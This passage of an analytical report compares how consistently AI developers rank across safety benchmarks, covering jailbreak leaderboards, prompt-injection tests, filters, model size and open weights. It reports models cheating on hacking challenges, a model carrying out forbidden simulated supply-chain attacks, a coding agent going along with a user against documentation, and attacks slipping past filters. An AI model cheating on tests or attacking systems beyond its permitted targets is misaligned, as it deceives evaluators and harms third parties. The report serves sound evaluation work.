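Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead of Google on all six tests, and Google ranks ahead of xAI. A random order of the four developers would fit this pattern one time in twelve, so six matches are very unlikely to be luck, even though the tests are not fully independent (HELM AIR is one of the inputs to the AI Safety Index). The tests don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is safer, since Anthropic leads on three, OpenAI leads on two, and the jailbreak costs don't separate them.

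Other tests don't follow this pattern. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 also has the lowest rate of made-up answers on Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's new Safety Index covers neither prompt injection nor made-up answers. It starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas that call for judgement, such as manipulation and bias, so its ranking is most comparable with those of the jailbreak tests.

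Agreement is much weaker among the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the HELM AIR scores that reviewers saw for the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index.

| Developer | HELM AIR score (maximum 1) | Rank on HELM AIR | Rank in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.79 | 3 | 8 |
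| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 8 | 4 |

The two orders agree on 18 of 28 pairs (64%), and rho is 0.45. They agree on 14 of the 15 pairs that match a company in the index's top three with one of the five below, but on only two of the ten pairs among those five. Alibaba came last in the index because it discloses little, but its model refused harmful requests better than Google's did. xAI had the best index score of the five, but its model ranked last among them.

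F5 Labs' August results cover six of the developers in the Summer 2026 index. Eleven of the 15 pairs of developers (73%) are in the same order in both, and rho is 0.6. Alibaba again does much better on F5 Labs' test than in the index.

These shares are lower than the 82% to 95% of pairs that kept their order between consecutive editions of the index since Summer 2025. So the order differed more between the index and a model test from about the same date than between two editions of the index half a year apart. A buyer who sees a developer fall from third to sixth should first check whether both ranks come from the same test.

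### The same model on two tests

Some of this disagreement comes from testers picking different models from a company's range, but tests can also disagree about the same model. In October 2025, F5 Labs gave GPT-5 and Grok 4 similar safety scores, 79.0 and 76.1. A month later, the two models scored 0.93 and 0.40 on HELM AIR. Ordinary harmful requests and deliberate attacks can expose different weaknesses, and F5's scores for Grok have been erratic.

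GPT-6 Astra is a more worrying example, because two testers disagree on whether it was better or worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their permitted targets showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British institute AISI, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI used language models to simulate the whole exercise, so GPT-6 Astra attacked no real systems.

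Both testers ran the model without its usual safeguards, so filters don't explain why their results conflict. The tasks differed, and a model may learn to respect a list of permitted targets without learning to leave other people's software alone. AISI's result also weakens the case that OpenAI's models had improved by the autumn, at least for hacking tasks.

The wording of a test's instructions can affect a model's score as much as the task does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, the models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of attempts. When the instructions listed the forbidden shortcuts and set automatic failure as the penalty, the rate fell to 8.5%. That 24.5-point drop is far larger than the 4.3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in AISI's July study. The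 neutral instructions didn't forbid web searches, so Kouremetis may have counted some permitted tool use as cheating.

When given an anti-cheating instruction, most of the 22 models cheated less, but four cheated more. Two testers who word their instructions differently could therefore rank the same models differently, even if neither makes a mistake. A buyer can easily add a clear list of forbidden shortcuts to try to reduce cheating, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest wording.

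The choice of automatic marker seems to matter less. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared six versions of a model, in three sizes, with safety training either intact or disabled. It also varied which model asked the questions and which marked the answers. Scores depended more on which version was tested than on either of these, even among the versions with safety training intact. The study covers only one testing method and can't show how much scores change when the tasks change.

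### Nvidia's high and low scores

Nvidia is the clearest case of a developer whose rank depends on the test. On F5 Labs' August list, its Nemotron-3 Ultra was only 0.03 points behind Anthropic's Opus 5, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst in Gray Swan's November competition. Faisal reports that attacks on that model had a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts on the prompt injection benchmark.

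F5's score was probably not a fluke. The cloud company Ubicloud ran Nemotron 3 Ultra and three other models on five well-known safety benchmarks, and Nemotron's average of 93.6 was within 1.4 points of Claude's, though it scored only 75.2 on one of the five. Three of the four models also blocked every attack in a collection of old jailbreaks, but those attacks are public, so blocking them is weak evidence that a model would block new ones.

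Nvidia's two results may differ because Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is a weaker model, which would mean that safety varies widely among Nvidia's own models. Or both models may resist known attacks but fail against people who invent new ones, which would mean that the tests measure different things. Running Nemotron-3 Ultra through Gray Swan's competition would show which explanation is right.

### General capability

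*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) warned that a safety benchmark may largely measure how capable a model is. On such a benchmark, a developer could seem to improve safety just by building a more capable model, and it would keep its safety rank as long as it stayed ahead on capability.

Newer jailbreak results don't support this explanation. F5 Labs also gives each model a capability score, and among the ten models on the August 2026 list, the rank correlation between capability and security is 0.26. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ranked third on security and eighth on capability.

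Several capable models outside the top ten scored badly on security. Of the 31 models F5 Labs ranked on both measures, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came fourth on capability and 24th on security, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash came sixth and 28th. Grok 4.5 had the highest capability score of any xAI model so far and the lowest security score of all 31. Adding these three and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to the top ten makes the correlation between capability and security slightly negative, at −0.17. F5 Labs picked these four because they stand out, so −0.17 is too low an estimate for all 31. The capability scores are also rough, since Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 53.4% to 41.7% in a month.

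Comparisons between models from the same company, which hold its general approach roughly constant, don't show that stronger models are safer either. In EuroSafeAI's ranking, DeepSeek's older V3.2 scored three points higher than V4 Pro, and Google's older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But OpenAI's models improved with each release, from 71 for GPT-5.3 Chat to 76 for GPT-5.5. Capability probably matters more for tests that depend on knowledge, such as the net score on Omniscience.

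### Open weights

Open-weight models do worse on average. On Gray Swan's cheating test, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, according to Faisal, while closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. But the two worst models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are also closed. On jailbreaks, F5 Labs found that three of the four most capable open-weight lines were in the bottom third for security, while the fourth, MiniMax-M3, came tenth. Grok 4.5 came last, and F5 Labs concluded that the gap between capability and security "follows the model rather than the license."

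The effect of openness on scores is hard to separate from the effect of the developer, because most companies in these tests release nearly all their leading models the same way, either open-weight or closed. OpenAI is an exception, with an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120b, alongside its closed ones. GPT-OSS scored lowest of the OpenAI models listed in all three usable F5 Labs monthly tables that include it. In April 2026 it scored 75.8, while the others scored between 89.3 and 94.4, but in June it trailed GPT-5.5 by only a point. GPT-OSS is older than most of the models it trailed, so age could explain part of the gap.

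Knowing that OpenAI made a model is therefore less useful for predicting its safety score if the model is open. If a developer changes its release policy, as Meta or Mistral might, its earlier record would be weaker evidence than usual of how its new models will score.

### Model size

Model size has no consistent effect across companies. Alibaba's smallest Qwen models had almost no resistance to jailbreaks, and Meta's smallest model had the worst scores in much of Bosnjakovic's study. At Anthropic, the small model often does better. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than every listed Opus model in each of F5 Labs' monthly tables from March to August 2026. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models also scored higher in November 2025, with GPT-5 Nano at 85.6, Mini at 84.5 and the full GPT-5 at 80.3.

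One possible reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI give their small models much the same safety training or filters as their large ones, while companies that release small models for use on phones do not. A small model may also fail to follow a complicated attack. In either case, a buyer of small models needs to know how the developer treats them, which a ranking of flagship models can't show.

Whether a new generation improves can also depend on model size. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* compared old and new Qwen models and found that the larger model had improved while the smaller one had got worse. The researchers suspect that pushing a small model hard for capability leaves less room for safety training, but they haven't tested this.

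### Filters and other software around the model

A filter can give all of a developer's models similar scores on the requests it is built to catch. The developer effect would then look strong even if the models themselves were very different, and it would disappear for any customer who uses the models without the filter.

How much a filter helps depends on the attack. F5 Labs summarises a test of separate filter models against attacks that ask a model to reason from a false moral rule. The attacks got past one filter, ShieldGemma-9B, 96.3% of the time. Another, Aegis Defensive, let through only 16.6%, but did so by marking 69.3% of the samples as needing caution, which would make it tiresome in daily use. A developer that relies on filters could therefore rank high for safety on weapons requests but low on moral arguments.

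The software that lets a model act as an agent can also affect how it behaves. Parikh tested coding agents by having a user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's program, and in all six in another program, OpenCode. With so few replies, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to test the whole product the hospital will use.

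None of these studies separates the developer's effect from the effects of capability, openness, size, release date and filters all at once. A study that did would need more than five developers, models of matching size from each, and tests with the filters both on and off. Until such a study exists, the shares calculated above are best read as upper limits on how much of the score comes from a developer's training methods, because they include everything else its models have in common.

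### All the series compared

The shares below use the longest span available for each series. The AI Safety Index has a second row for its latest step because that step covers more companies. The AI Security Leaderboard and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index are missing because each has published only one round.

| Series | Developers | Span | Pairs that kept their order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
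| AI Safety Index | 6 | December 2024 to July 2026 | 12 of 15 (80%) | Reviewers know which company they are grading |
| AI Safety Index, latest step | 8 | December 2025 to July 2026 | 23 of 28 (82%) | Below the top three, the order held no better than chance |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 6 | October 2023 to December 2025 | 3 of 15 (20%) | Only nine of 100 questions stayed the same |
| CASI, jailbreaks | 4 | October 2025 to August 2026 | 5 of 6 (83%) | The attacks change every month |
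| MASK, lying under pressure | 6 | Models from mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 11 of 15 (73%) | Few comparable scores for later models |
| Omniscience, made-up answers | 3 | November 2025 to November 2026 | 0 of 3 (0%) | The questions changed in October 2026 |
| Cheating | 2 | July to December 2026 | 0 of 1 (0%) | Two different tests, and only one pair |
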